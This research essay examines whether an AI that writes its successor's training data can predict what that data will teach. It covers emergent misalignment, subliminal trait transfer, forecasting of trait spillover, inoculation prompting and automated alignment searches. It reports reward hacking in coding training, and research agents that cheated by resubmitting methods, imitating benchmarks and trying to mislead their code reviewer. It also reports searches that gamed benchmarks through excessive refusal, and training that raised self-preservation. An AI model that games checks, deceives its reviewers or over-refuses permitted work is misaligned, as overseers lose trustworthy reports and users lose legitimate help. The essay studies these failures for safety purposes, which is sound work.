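Before releasing the first results in February 2025, the team checked whether other researchers could have predicted them. According to an announcement quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), the researchers surveyed read a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones and rated how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *On Emergent Misalignment* recounts that Evans cited this survey when people on Twitter called the outcome obvious. The participants didn't know which results were real, so hindsight could not have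 affected their ratings. But Evans calls it a little survey, and it tested people's expectations, not those of language models.

The size of the effect is disputed. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a forum post about later experiments, complained that the headline figures depend on hand-picked questions or on asking for answers in Python format, which makes the test resemble the training. The commenter thought the cleanest replication, in an open Qwen model, was not really notable. Betley and colleagues do report that misalignment increases as a question's format gets closer to that of the training data. But other teams have since reported misalignment rates of up to 40% after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, so the effect does exist.

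It has also turned up in more ordinary training. Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic researchers put a Claude model through something close to the company's standard coding training, including some tasks it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat, and then misbehaved in ways unrelated to code. He also described models that Anthropic had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that it could measure dangerous abilities. These models turned out to have some malicious tendencies, which Anthropic hadn't intended, and its staff were already using them in work on the next generation.

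Harmless training data can have effects that people don't expect. Evans's team trained a model on about 200 questions and answers about birds, using only 19th-century names that have since fallen out of use. The model then behaved as if it were still the 19th century. It might name the electric telegraph as a recent invention, and it expressed some of the period's beliefs about gender. The team discovered this by accident, and they don't yet understand why it happens in only some models.

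They then deliberately looked for a harmful version. They trained a model on 90 innocuous facts, such as a taste for Wagner, that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. The model adopted his name and gave his opinions on politics, a subject the data did not cover. When they put the facts in a slightly different format and mixed them into ordinary mathematics training data, so that the facts made up 3% of the total, the model took on the persona only for questions in that format.

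Anyone who checked those 90 examples one at a time would have passed all of them, so a forecaster has to consider what the examples imply together. An AI might be better at this than a person. Evans points out that a similar dataset could describe an obscure figure whom few reviewers would recognise but whom a language model knows from its training data. Before training, an AI writing training data could ask what sort of character would give all of these answers. For several thousand careful replies about diets and court rulings, it might find that both a truthful adviser and a lawyer drafting disclaimers fit.

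### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even that question doesn't help when the trait leaves no visible trace in the data. Evans described an experiment in which his team made a model like owls and had it continue thousands of number sequences. They removed any sequence with numbers that people might associate with owls, then trained a second model on the rest, which then preferred owls about 60% of the time. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and the two models the teacher and the student.

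The transfer worked when the teacher and the student came from the same base model, but not from one of OpenAI's GPT models to Meta's Llama. Evans takes this as evidence that the numbers carry no hidden meaning, because models from both companies learn from much the same text and would both have picked up any such meaning.

A model with two adjustable numbers, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose its liking for owls equals b and how it continues a number sequence depends on a + b. Both numbers start at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises b to 1, which also raises a + b to 1. A student that starts from the same zeros is then trained only to copy the teacher's sequences. Training adjusts a and b equally, because they have the same effect on the sum, and stops when each is 0.5. The student now continues sequences exactly as the teacher does and likes owls half as much, though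 no owl appeared in its training data. If the student's liking for owls had depended on a third number, c, copying the sequences would not have affected it. This is roughly the case for two models with different starting weights, since the same behaviour depends on different parameters in each.

The general argument works in the same way. Let δ be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be a table of how strongly each output responds to each parameter. For small changes, the teacher's outputs on any text differ from the student's by about Jδ. One small training step toward those outputs changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

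δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖²

*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a theorem by Cloud and colleagues about a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs. If both models started from the same weights, a single sufficiently small training step on any teacher output, whatever the text is about, moves the student toward the teacher on average, or at least not away from it. The theorem leaves open how small the step must be.

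It also concerns the parameters as a whole, so a student may not acquire a particular trait intact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave a Qwen model preferences for each of 30 colours and measured which preferences its students acquired from number sequences. Students' preferences often shifted toward similar colours too, and sometimes a related colour gained more than the one the teacher preferred. So even a model that knew exactly which trait it had could be wrong about which one its successor would acquire from its data.

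*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that most of the transfer of a trait from teacher to student depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens (words or pieces of words). Hiding those positions from the student mostly stops the transfer. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that hiding only the first such token in each example, about 6% of the tokens, weakened the transfer, but the trait still grew much stronger as the data increased from 10,000 examples to 60,000. A model could use this method to clean the data it writes, but it would have to know about the trait first, because it would need to compare its choices with those of a version of itself without the trait.

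If a model has the values its developers want, subliminal learning helps it pass them on to a successor that starts from the same base model. Everything the model writes as training data pulls the successor slightly toward it, including toward good values that it can't describe or never thought to demonstrate. This effect adds to that of the distinguishing cases the model writes on purpose.

A model that writes training data can't choose which of its traits the data passes on. If it habitually hedges but writes plain answers about bleach and ammonia, the content teaches plainness, while the text also pulls the trained model slightly toward the writer's own traits. The content would presumably have the stronger effect in this case. On subjects the examples never mention, nothing would oppose the pull, and rereading the examples wouldn't reveal it. Evans warns against training on the output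 of a model that may be misaligned and relying on filters to remove the bad examples.

Developers often build a more capable successor from a new base model, and both the help and the harm would then largely, though perhaps not entirely, disappear. Evans mentions a Google DeepMind finding about Gemini models, which tended to insist that it could not yet be 2026. The habit passed between two separately trained models of different sizes, even though the researchers had filtered out examples of it. Evans thinks the filters probably missed some subtle meaning in the text, which is a different mechanism with much the same result.

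### Asking models to forecast spillover

A surprising result shows only that people failed to predict it. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured how well various forecasters, including the model being trained, predict spillover, which is the change in one trait caused by training a model on another. They studied 24 traits, among them power-seeking, flattery, cooperation, caring about animals and how confidently a model states its opinions.

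For each trait, they wrote at least 100 test questions and had another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, score each answer from 0 to 100. A change from 50 to 60 is less remarkable than one from 90 to 100, so they stretched the ends of the scale before averaging. A score s becomes

logit((s + 0.5) / 101), where logit(q) = ln(q / (1 − q))

On this scale, a score of 50 becomes 0, a score of 90 becomes about 2.15 and a score of 99 about 4.2, so the last nine points count for nearly as much as the forty before them. The researchers averaged these values over the test questions and divided by their standard deviation, σ, to get a model's level of trait B. The spillover from A to B is then

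S(A → B) = level of B after eliciting A − level of B before

A spillover of 1 means that the average answer moved by one standard deviation.

Hunter and colleagues elicited each trait in four ways. Two used the prompt, either giving the model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) or showing it eight examples of the trait. The other two changed the model's parameters, either by fine-tuning on 50 examples or by reinforcement learning with the judge's score as the reward. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The base version can't follow a system prompt, and Nemotron didn't get the eight-example treatment, which left 240 runs. They discarded 24 of these because the target trait had barely moved. In the rest, the other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the target trait.

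The researchers then asked each model whether fine-tuning it on one trait would raise another, lower it or leave it unchanged. Sometimes they asked directly, sometimes they first had the model reflect on a theory that fine-tuning selects among characters learned earlier, and sometimes they replaced the trait's name with five training examples. They also gave the task to Claude Opus 5.5, which could read the definitions, test questions and scoring rules but no results. The table gives the rank correlation of these forecasts, and of simpler predictors, with the actual spillover from fine-tuning.

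| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with measured spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of teaching the same model other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on examples of nothing in particular | 0.34 |
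| Known correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast about itself | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of B on A | 0.18 |

The models' forecasts about themselves accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in ranks, estimated by squaring the rank correlation. Opus's forecasts accounted for about 12%, and forecasts based on the same fine-tuning of other models for about half. The models predicted the direction of change correctly 60% of the time, and Opus 64%.

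Opus is far more capable than the other models and, unlike them, could study the tests. It also made one forecast for all three models, so it wasn't using knowledge of any particular one. The gap between 0.24 and 0.35 is therefore weak evidence about the value of self-knowledge. Still, if models had much private insight into how training changes them, one would expect them to compete with Opus here, and Nemotron did no better than a nine-billion-parameter model.

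The researchers gave Opus ten different sets of instructions. Some told it to assume a theory, such as that training teaches surface style or that it shifts the model's character. Opus predicted best when it reasoned about subliminal learning or followed no theory, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. It evidently has some sense of what training does, but none of the theories made it a good forecaster.

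A forecast that ignored the trait being taught and used only the average effect of teaching other traits did far better than Opus, because each model tends to change in characteristic ways whatever it learns. Hunter and colleagues call this drift. After fine-tuning on almost anything, Qwen3.5-9B was more likely to claim to be sentient, refused fewer harmful requests and cared less about the user. The drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the finished model and its base version, as if any fine-tuning partly undid the model's training as an assistant. For an AI writing its successor's training data, this drift would be among the most useful things to know about the successor, and it is a fact about the successor's earlier training, not about the writer's values.

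A system prompt takes almost no compute and needs no training, yet it predicted the effects of fine-tuning better than any language model's judgement did. One possible reason is that prompting and fine-tuning push the model toward a similar character. An author could instruct the successor's starting model to behave as the examples do, then measure what else changes. This prediction works less well if the author trains with scores instead of examples. Teaching the same trait by reinforcement learning and by fine-tuning produced noticeably different side effects, with a correlation of only 0.42, so an author would have to predict the effects of the training method as well as those of the trait.

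### Side effects of teaching good behaviour

Training data written with good intentions can still teach worrying traits. Fine-tuning models on cooperation made them more willing to comply with harmful requests (+0.84), more punitive (+0.62), less agreeable (−0.52) and less caring toward the user (−0.52). Correlations between human traits predicted the opposite. Training on virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56, and training on rule-based ethics raised self-preservation by 0.57. Training models to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, the largest effect of a benign trait on a worrying one.

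Training for certainty is relevant to the example of truth and caution, because an author that wanted its successor to hedge less might train it to state its views confidently. In this study, such training reduced agreeableness by 2.2 on average, although the forecast based on human psychology was a change of about zero. The training examples rewarded overconfidence, so they went further than plain answers to settled questions would. But an author reading a set of confident answers would see no sign that training on them would also make its successor less agreeable.

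Training a model on a harmful trait was not much help in finding which harmless traits would raise it. If training on trait A raised trait B exactly as much as training on B raised A, developers could train a model to be spiteful and note which harmless traits rose along with it. But the two effects were nearly unrelated for fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.18. For reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.56.

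Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so some of what looks unpredictable may be chance. The correlation of 0.71 between models shows that a good deal of the spillover is not chance. Fifty examples per trait is far fewer than an author would write, and the researchers cite others' warning that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for broadly trained ones. Fine-tuning for care of the user and for agreeableness failed to raise those traits in the two finished models, so the study can't show what else successful training would have taught them. The models that forecast their own changes were small or medium-sized. Nobody asked Opus to predict how fine-tuning would change it, which is closer to the position of an AI training its successor.

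One result suggests that self-knowledge could help a model predict what its data will teach. In an earlier version of the study, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on answers from three other models, without trying to teach any trait. The Llama model tended to shift toward whichever model had written the data. The correlation between its shift and the writer's difference from Llama was 0.90 for one writer and 0.71 for another, but 0.38 for the third, no better than chance. The forecast "it will become more like me" would have been right for two of the three writers, provided the writer knew its own traits. The researchers learned those traits by measuring them, and the writer would probably have to do the same.

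### Learning to forecast from past results

Models may be able to learn forecasting. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of competing research ideas from conference papers and asked which had performed better on the papers' tests. GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time, even with help from a system that searched earlier papers, and the other leading models of the time did about as well. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1 was right on 77% of 1,585 newer ones.

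On 45 pairs about language models, the trained system got 29 right, while majority votes among groups of five researchers who knew the topics were right on 22. The system reached 63.6% accuracy on unpublished projects that it couldn't have read about. Training a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on the same examples raised its accuracy only from 45% to 53.7%, so the skill seems to need a capable model with recent knowledge as well as the examples. Training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering brought no improvement.

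These pairs concern which method scores higher, but a method can score well while teaching something unwanted. The same limitation applies to *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave models the first fifth of a real training run's curve, along with the run's settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. On its scale, 0 means no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 means a perfect forecast. For loss, the measure of error that training reduces, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program 0.62. For the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 and the curve fitter 0.13.

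One experiment came closer to foresight. Zhao's team trained 72 small models and, in half of them, changed the code partway through training to freeze part of the model. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 saw only the period before the change and a description of it, and both picked the run that ended better in all 36 pairs. Picking whichever run was ahead just before the change was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and it rose by 0.116. This effect could not be read from the earlier curves, so the two models' forecasts must have relied on some knowledge of what such a change does.

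The models were much worse at predicting which runs would fail. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, every general monitor caught fewer than half of the runs that eventually failed. Letting the models use tools and search the literature made each forecast several times more expensive but hardly more accurate. But showing GPT-5.6 Sol three related past runs cut its error in predicting loss curves by 39%.

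A loss curve is also a very poor guide to a model's goals or even, as Yang and Park found, to how it will handle a new kind of question. Both forecasting studies suggest that models improve when they can learn from many past results, but almost no such records are public for traits. Developers could make them by testing the same set of traits before and after every fine-tuning run. A model trained on those records might well do better than Opus's 0.35. Someone could try this on a small scale by training a forecaster on some of the traits in Hunter's data and testing it on the others. If it worked, the skill would come from the records, and any capable model with access to them could acquire it.

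### Using a correct forecast

An author that foresees an unwanted lesson can sometimes keep the data and add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, a method called inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to school mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learned both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

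Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising. Training changes a model in proportion to how badly it predicted the data, so if the prompt already accounts for the Spanish, training does less to make the model speak Spanish everywhere. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found the same effect in four settings. For example, to prevent a model from learning to cheat on coding tasks, they asked in the training prompts for code that passes only the given tests. The prompts that most strongly produced the bad behaviour before training were the best at preventing it afterwards, so developers can choose among prompts without training a model on each one.

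In the case of truth and caution, the author could put "You hedge even when the evidence is settled" before its own examples. The successor might then learn the facts in them without the hedging. But the author has to know that it hedges in its examples. Tan and colleagues found that prompts worked only if they described the behaviour. For insecure code, telling the model that its code often contains subtle errors worked, but telling it only that it writes code did not.

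The description could be quite general. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including one of harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music, and the models still learned the narrow habit. When the bad behaviour depended on a secret trigger, a prompt that mentioned "an unusual token" worked without naming the token, while prompts that mentioned no trigger were much less effective. So a rough forecast can be enough if it gets the kind of problem right. A prompt about malice would presumably do nothing to stop a successor from learning excessive caution.

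The method can also fail in ways that are hard to notice. Tan and colleagues found that inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it somewhat worse at learning to use capitals, for reasons they couldn't identify, and that suitable prompts could still bring out the suppressed behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" prompt still gave misaligned answers under various system prompts, including benign ones. Evans described a similar problem with diluting bad data. After training on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained something poisonous, a model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry. A successor like that would pass most tests, and the model that created it might conclude that its forecast had worked.

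Concept ablation, a technique from Casademunt and colleagues, instead suppresses the pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to an unwanted concept during fine-tuning, so that training can't make use of it. Betley and colleagues report that such interventions can substantially reduce emergent misalignment. Researchers also have to decide which concept to suppress with this method. For hedging, they would need to find a pattern for needless caution that is separate from the one for honest doubt.

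The researchers who tested these methods mostly knew the unwanted lesson in advance, because they had put it into the data or seen it in earlier training runs. An author relying on foresight alone would have to identify the lesson before any training run had revealed it.

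## Whether experiments on candidate successors can replace foresight

An author that can't predict what its data will teach can train a model and find out. It could write 50 versions of the data, train a candidate on each, test the candidates and keep the version that worked. In the truth-and-caution example, it might ask each candidate several hundred settled questions and count the needless qualifications. It wouldn't have to know why one version taught hedging and another didn't.

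Trying many versions can make up for poor foresight. Suppose only one version in twenty would produce a good successor, and the AI can't tell in advance which. If it tries 50 versions with a reliable test, its chance of finding at least one good one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But real tests are noisy, so a search through many candidates favours those that scored well by luck. If 150 candidates were equally good, the highest score among them would on average be about 2.6 standard errors too high. The AI therefore needs to check its chosen candidate with a second test that played no part in the choice.

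Human researchers can also train and test candidates, and they don't need to know anything about the AI's values to do it. The AI has an advantage over them only if it can run experiments that people with the same computing power could not.

### Experiments that might need an AI

Three kinds of experiment might give an AI this advantage: ordinary experiments it runs faster and more cheaply than people can, experiments it scores by its own judgement, and experiments on copies of itself.

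A person with the same hardware could launch the same training runs for ordinary experiments, but would take longer to think of them, write the code and read the results. The delay can matter a great deal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, worries in an essay on automating alignment research that AI labour could speed up the development of more capable systems while safety work is still limited by scarce, slow human labour. But people can avoid much of the delay by handing their experiments to AI agents, which needn't include the model whose successor is in training.

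Some qualities cannot be scored automatically. Carlsmith distinguishes between research where the only question is whether a number went up, normal science, and conceptual research, where people can do little to check a result except think about it. The qualifications in a successor's answers can be counted, but it is much harder to measure whether its caution suits the evidence in a disputed medical case, so an author might grade the candidates' answers by its own sense of what is right. People can run this experiment too, by sending the answers to the author and asking for marks. They would get the same judgement unless the author marked differently when people asked, and they could compare its marks with those of other models and of doctors.

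An author could also train a copy of itself on its proposed data and compare the copy's answers with its own. The copy starts with the author's parameters, so any consistent difference comes from the training. The result would be a good guide to a successor that starts from the same model. But the developers control the parameters, so the author can train a copy only if they allow it, and they can train one without its help. Outside researchers usually can't run the experiment because they don't have access to the parameters.

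One practical use for copies and close relatives is writing training data. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on answers that expressed concern for animals or a wish to keep running. The model's score on a test of hard science questions fell more when GPT-4.1 had rewritten the answers to bring out the reasons than when the small model had rewritten them itself. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also did damage, while those by a larger Qwen model did about as little as the small model's own. However, GPT-4.1's rewrites taught the two traits more strongly, so an author that closely resembles its successor might do less harm but also have less influence. Human researchers can get the same benefit by asking the model being trained to rewrite its own data.

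### A search by automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried such a search on real models. They built research agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to repair known faults in small language models, of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The ten faults were caving in to users, complying with disguised harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in documents, power-seeking, deception, making unsupported claims, social bias, violating privacy, gaming a measure of success, and concealing uncertainty. The researchers chose each model because it had plenty of room to improve on its fault.

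For each fault, the agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each benchmark b:

closed(b) = (score after training − score before) / (best possible score − score before)

The researchers then combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n values and takes the nth root. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

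Before each search, four agents surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel until their scores stopped rising, for at most 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it. Agents posted their results and code to a forum where the other four could build on them.

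The rules barred the agents from training the small model on benchmark questions, on answers they wrote themselves, or on answers from a stronger model. Most methods used the small model's own outputs, sorted or corrected by fixed rules. The agents were therefore not passing on their own values or habits, and the study tests their skill at searching rather than their self-knowledge.

On all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For each fault, the researchers then took the leading method that did best on this hidden benchmark and tested it in two more ways. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents situations and talks to the model under test, and a judge scores the tested model's worst behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge. The chosen methods reduced the faults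 in almost every combination of fault and conversation length. The researchers also applied the same methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted.

After the repairs, the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues point out that their check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so it rules out a collapse but not a moderate decline.

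The work on deception shows what the agents could foresee. The small Gemma model correctly named Australia's capital when asked plainly, but might give a different answer if the user offered a tip or asked it to continue a document that named the wrong city. Training it to stick to its belief regardless of the surrounding text could teach it a proxy, which is to ignore or contradict any added text, including legitimate instructions. The best method, which closed 82% of the gap, used pairs of prompts that were identical except that the planted statement was true in one and false in the other. These pairs distinguish the intended behavior from the proxy. The agent had named the proxy in its paper before that training run, though it may have learned about it from earlier runs. The best human proposal included true statements as controls for much the same reason, so people had foreseen the problem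 too.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the faults. The participants had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents overtook that idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

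The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The scoring also put single attempts at a disadvantage, because failing to improve on even one benchmark reduced the total to zero. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. A fairer test would give people the same GPUs, the same 48 hours and a score after every attempt.

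The agents cost about $4 an hour in language model charges, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Eight hours of a researcher's time therefore cost $1,200, which would pay for 300 agent-hours, more than the 240 that five agents use in 48 hours. This price difference is the strongest evidence that automated experiments are more than a convenience. But any capable agent would offer the same saving, and people can hire one as easily as an author can.

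Human ideas didn't help as starting points either. Thirty searches that each began with a human idea did no better than 30 that began without one. Giving the five agents in a team different human ideas made the early attempts more varied, but the added variety disappeared within about 20 methods. People still chose the faults and benchmarks and wrote the rules, and Chen and colleagues suggest that people keep doing so while agents search for methods.

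### When the search finds a shortcut

After the searches, a separate monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods, and the researchers excluded the 39 (2.4%) in which they confirmed cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that noise would raise its score. In ten, an agent had used training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent had tried to mislead the reviewer who approved the code. Some agents did more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor caught.

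A search can also go wrong without any cheating. Chen and colleagues ran one team on a single benchmark for resisting hidden instructions. Its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but 2.0% on a second benchmark for the same fault, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). They repeated this with three teams of eight agents working on harmful requests, each team with a different benchmark. The agents trained and scored 453 methods and improved on their own benchmarks, but each team's winning method averaged almost no change on three benchmarks the team hadn't worked on.

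Many methods raised the score by making the model refuse more. On one benchmark, the methods that failed a check for refusing harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. A model that refuses anything suspicious gets a perfect score on a test made up entirely of harmful requests, so the search can select this proxy goal just as training can. Chen and colleagues say it is hard to foresee how well a method found on one benchmark will generalize, and recommend using as many benchmarks as possible.

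An author may not need to search for the best method. Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from different parts of the leaderboard for two faults, deception and obeying hidden instructions. Scores ran from 1 to 10, with lower being safer. The untrained models scored 7.5 for deception and 8.7 for obeying hidden instructions. A middling method reduced these to 5.4 and 2.5, and the winning methods scored 5.7 and 2.1. If this pattern is general, finding a reasonably good method gives most of the benefit, and the last hundred attempts add little. The audit covered only four methods for each fault, which is too few to be sure.

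### One Claude model trains another

In most of the study, a strong model repaired much weaker ones. Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to an AI training its successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on an index of general ability (158 against 156). The early version had some initial training with alignment material but not most of what Anthropic normally adds before release. Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten faults together, and the researchers rejected any attempt that clearly worsened one of them.

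In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. The best contained around 2,400 examples, at most a hundredth of what published recipes use for this stage. Training on it brought the model to 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after its full training.

This experiment comes closer to the author's position than any earlier one described here, and it succeeded without a prediction of what each dataset would teach. But the 65% comes from the same audit that guided the search, and it is the best of more than 50 noisy results. The audit covers ten faults, and Anthropic's training also has many aims that the audit doesn't measure. Sonnet 5's self-knowledge doesn't seem to have helped, since the winning examples came from simple templates and public datasets that a person could have assembled.

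It is unclear how much an author can achieve by writing training data alone. Sonnet 5 could change only the data and still came close to the released model. But when Chen and colleagues limited agents to ordinary fine-tuning of a 2-billion-parameter model that caved in to users, the agents closed only 4.5% of the gap, even though they could construct almost any data. They closed 26.4% when they could also change the training method. The researchers ran each condition once, on one fault and one small model. An Opus checkpoint may learn more from good examples than a model that small.

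### What candidates cost

The small candidates took little compute because each began from a finished model and had only half an hour of further training. Larger ones take more, even when they start the same way. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had twelve agents with eight GPUs each work for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, about 16,000 GPU-hours in total. The agents submitted 341 versions for scoring, an average of at most 47 GPU-hours each. A second week went into a model with 72 billion parameters. Both models improved on all ten faults.

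Training from scratch is much more expensive. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, estimate that training a model with 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens of text takes about 45 GPU-hours, or about $640 at their price of $14.21 per GPU-hour. Testing 25,600 proposed changes this way would cost over $16 million. The open model DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, nearly 1,400 times as many as the model in that estimate, and such models also train on far more text. An author couldn't expect its developers to build 50 of them for comparison.

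The AI could still run many fine-tuning experiments on the one large base model that the developers build, as Sonnet 5 did with the early Opus checkpoint. This avoids some guesswork because the candidates share the successor's early training, which Yang and Park found mattered more than the fine-tuning seed. But if all the candidates turn out badly, the AI can no longer change that early training.

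A developer can get some candidates with almost no extra work by saving copies of a model during training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy of each model every five steps while they fine-tuned it on insecure code, and tested the copies for both coding skill and wider misbehaviour. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they could have stopped at a copy that had learned at least 90% of the skill and showed no significant misalignment. A developer who tests saved copies doesn't have to predict when misalignment will start.

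Testing can also be slow. Chen and colleagues expect some of the more serious faults to appear only when a model works on its own for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them reliably. They worry that alignment research could then progress more slowly than research on general ability, where feedback is easier to get.

### Choosing which experiments to run

When an author can run only some of the possible experiments, it has to guess which are worth running. Lin and colleagues studied this problem by using reinforcement learning to teach a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters to propose changes to how small language models are trained. Running every proposal would have cost too much, so GPT-6 Sol used the records of 100 real experiments to predict how much each one would help, and these predictions served as rewards.

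The average real gain from the proposals, J, can be split into two parts:

J = Ĵ + Δ

Training raises the average predicted gain without any information about the average prediction error, which is the real gain minus the predicted one. A proposer can therefore earn higher rewards by finding changes that the predictor overrates. GPT-6 Sol predicted that one change to the training algorithm would produce gains of 0.7 to 1.25 on the researchers' scale, but the real result was a loss of 1.46. When its records stayed fixed, this change grew from 30% to 79% of the proposals for one family of models.

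Lin and colleagues dealt with this by periodically running the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest and adding the real results to its records. After the first such correction, the share of proposals with the overrated change fell to 8%. Without corrections, GPT-6 Sol picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time at first but only 37% by the end, which is worse than chance. With corrections, it was still right 61% of the time by the end.

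With 200 real runs in all, the trained Qwen model's proposals improved ordinary language models by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. GPT-6 Sol's proposals averaged 6.2, even though it had 300 real records to consult. Randomly selecting which proposals to run, instead of taking the highest-rated ones, cut the Qwen model's average to 10.8. The best version still made the model worse with 39% of its proposals.

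An author could similarly predict what each version of its data will teach, train candidates on the versions it likes best, and correct its predictions from the results. Testing its favourites is important because it would otherwise use them untested. The method should work for traits only to the extent that someone can score them, and Lin and colleagues scored only how well the models predicted text.

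### From small candidates to a large successor

Developers could save a great deal by testing their training data on small models, if small models predicted how large ones would turn out. *Position* (2025), which proposes requiring AI companies to release small versions of their large models, argues that small models generally do predict this. Models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow, and experiments on toy networks suggest that the directions in a network's activity that represent particular concepts stay stable across sizes. The paper therefore predicts that a change that steers a concept in a one-billion-parameter model will steer the same concept in a model with 70 billion or even 700 billion parameters. It gives reasons to test this prediction but does not report a test of it.

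Some lessons have carried over between models of different sizes. Chen and colleagues' repairs worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. De la Fuente and Conmy found that text from an unrelated model damaged a student's abilities at 4 billion parameters, and they found signs of the same damage at 32 billion. At both sizes, text in the student's own style reduced the damage. They also used small models to test Kutasov and colleagues' finding that examples with reasons teach better than examples alone. A model taught to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box also boxed 10% of its answers to other kinds of question, but 95% if every training example began by stating that it always boxes its answers.

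In the same experiment, an irrelevant opening sentence, which said only that the question belonged to a larger set, raised the figure to 62.5%, and nobody could explain why. Without that comparison, a researcher might have credited the whole improvement to the stated reason. An experiment can show that a method works without showing which part of it is responsible, so it is hard to know whether the method will still work at a different size.

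*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a separate study by the same lead researcher, directly tested prediction across models. The researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and recorded whether each of 16 kinds of misbehaviour rose meaningfully. They then tried to forecast the results for the five most capable models, using results from the other 12 and data the forecaster hadn't seen in training. In their best system, an AI read the data and rated how strongly and how broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. The system combined these ratings with how often that kind of misbehaviour had appeared in the weaker models and how often the target model already showed it.

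Given one case where the misbehaviour rose and one where it didn't, this system assigned the higher probability to the right case 80% of the time. Leading language models asked for a direct forecast did so 48% to 65% of the time. Models forecasting their own results did so 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance, though they were less capable than the other forecasters. These results come from multiple-choice questions, and the models may behave differently in conversation.

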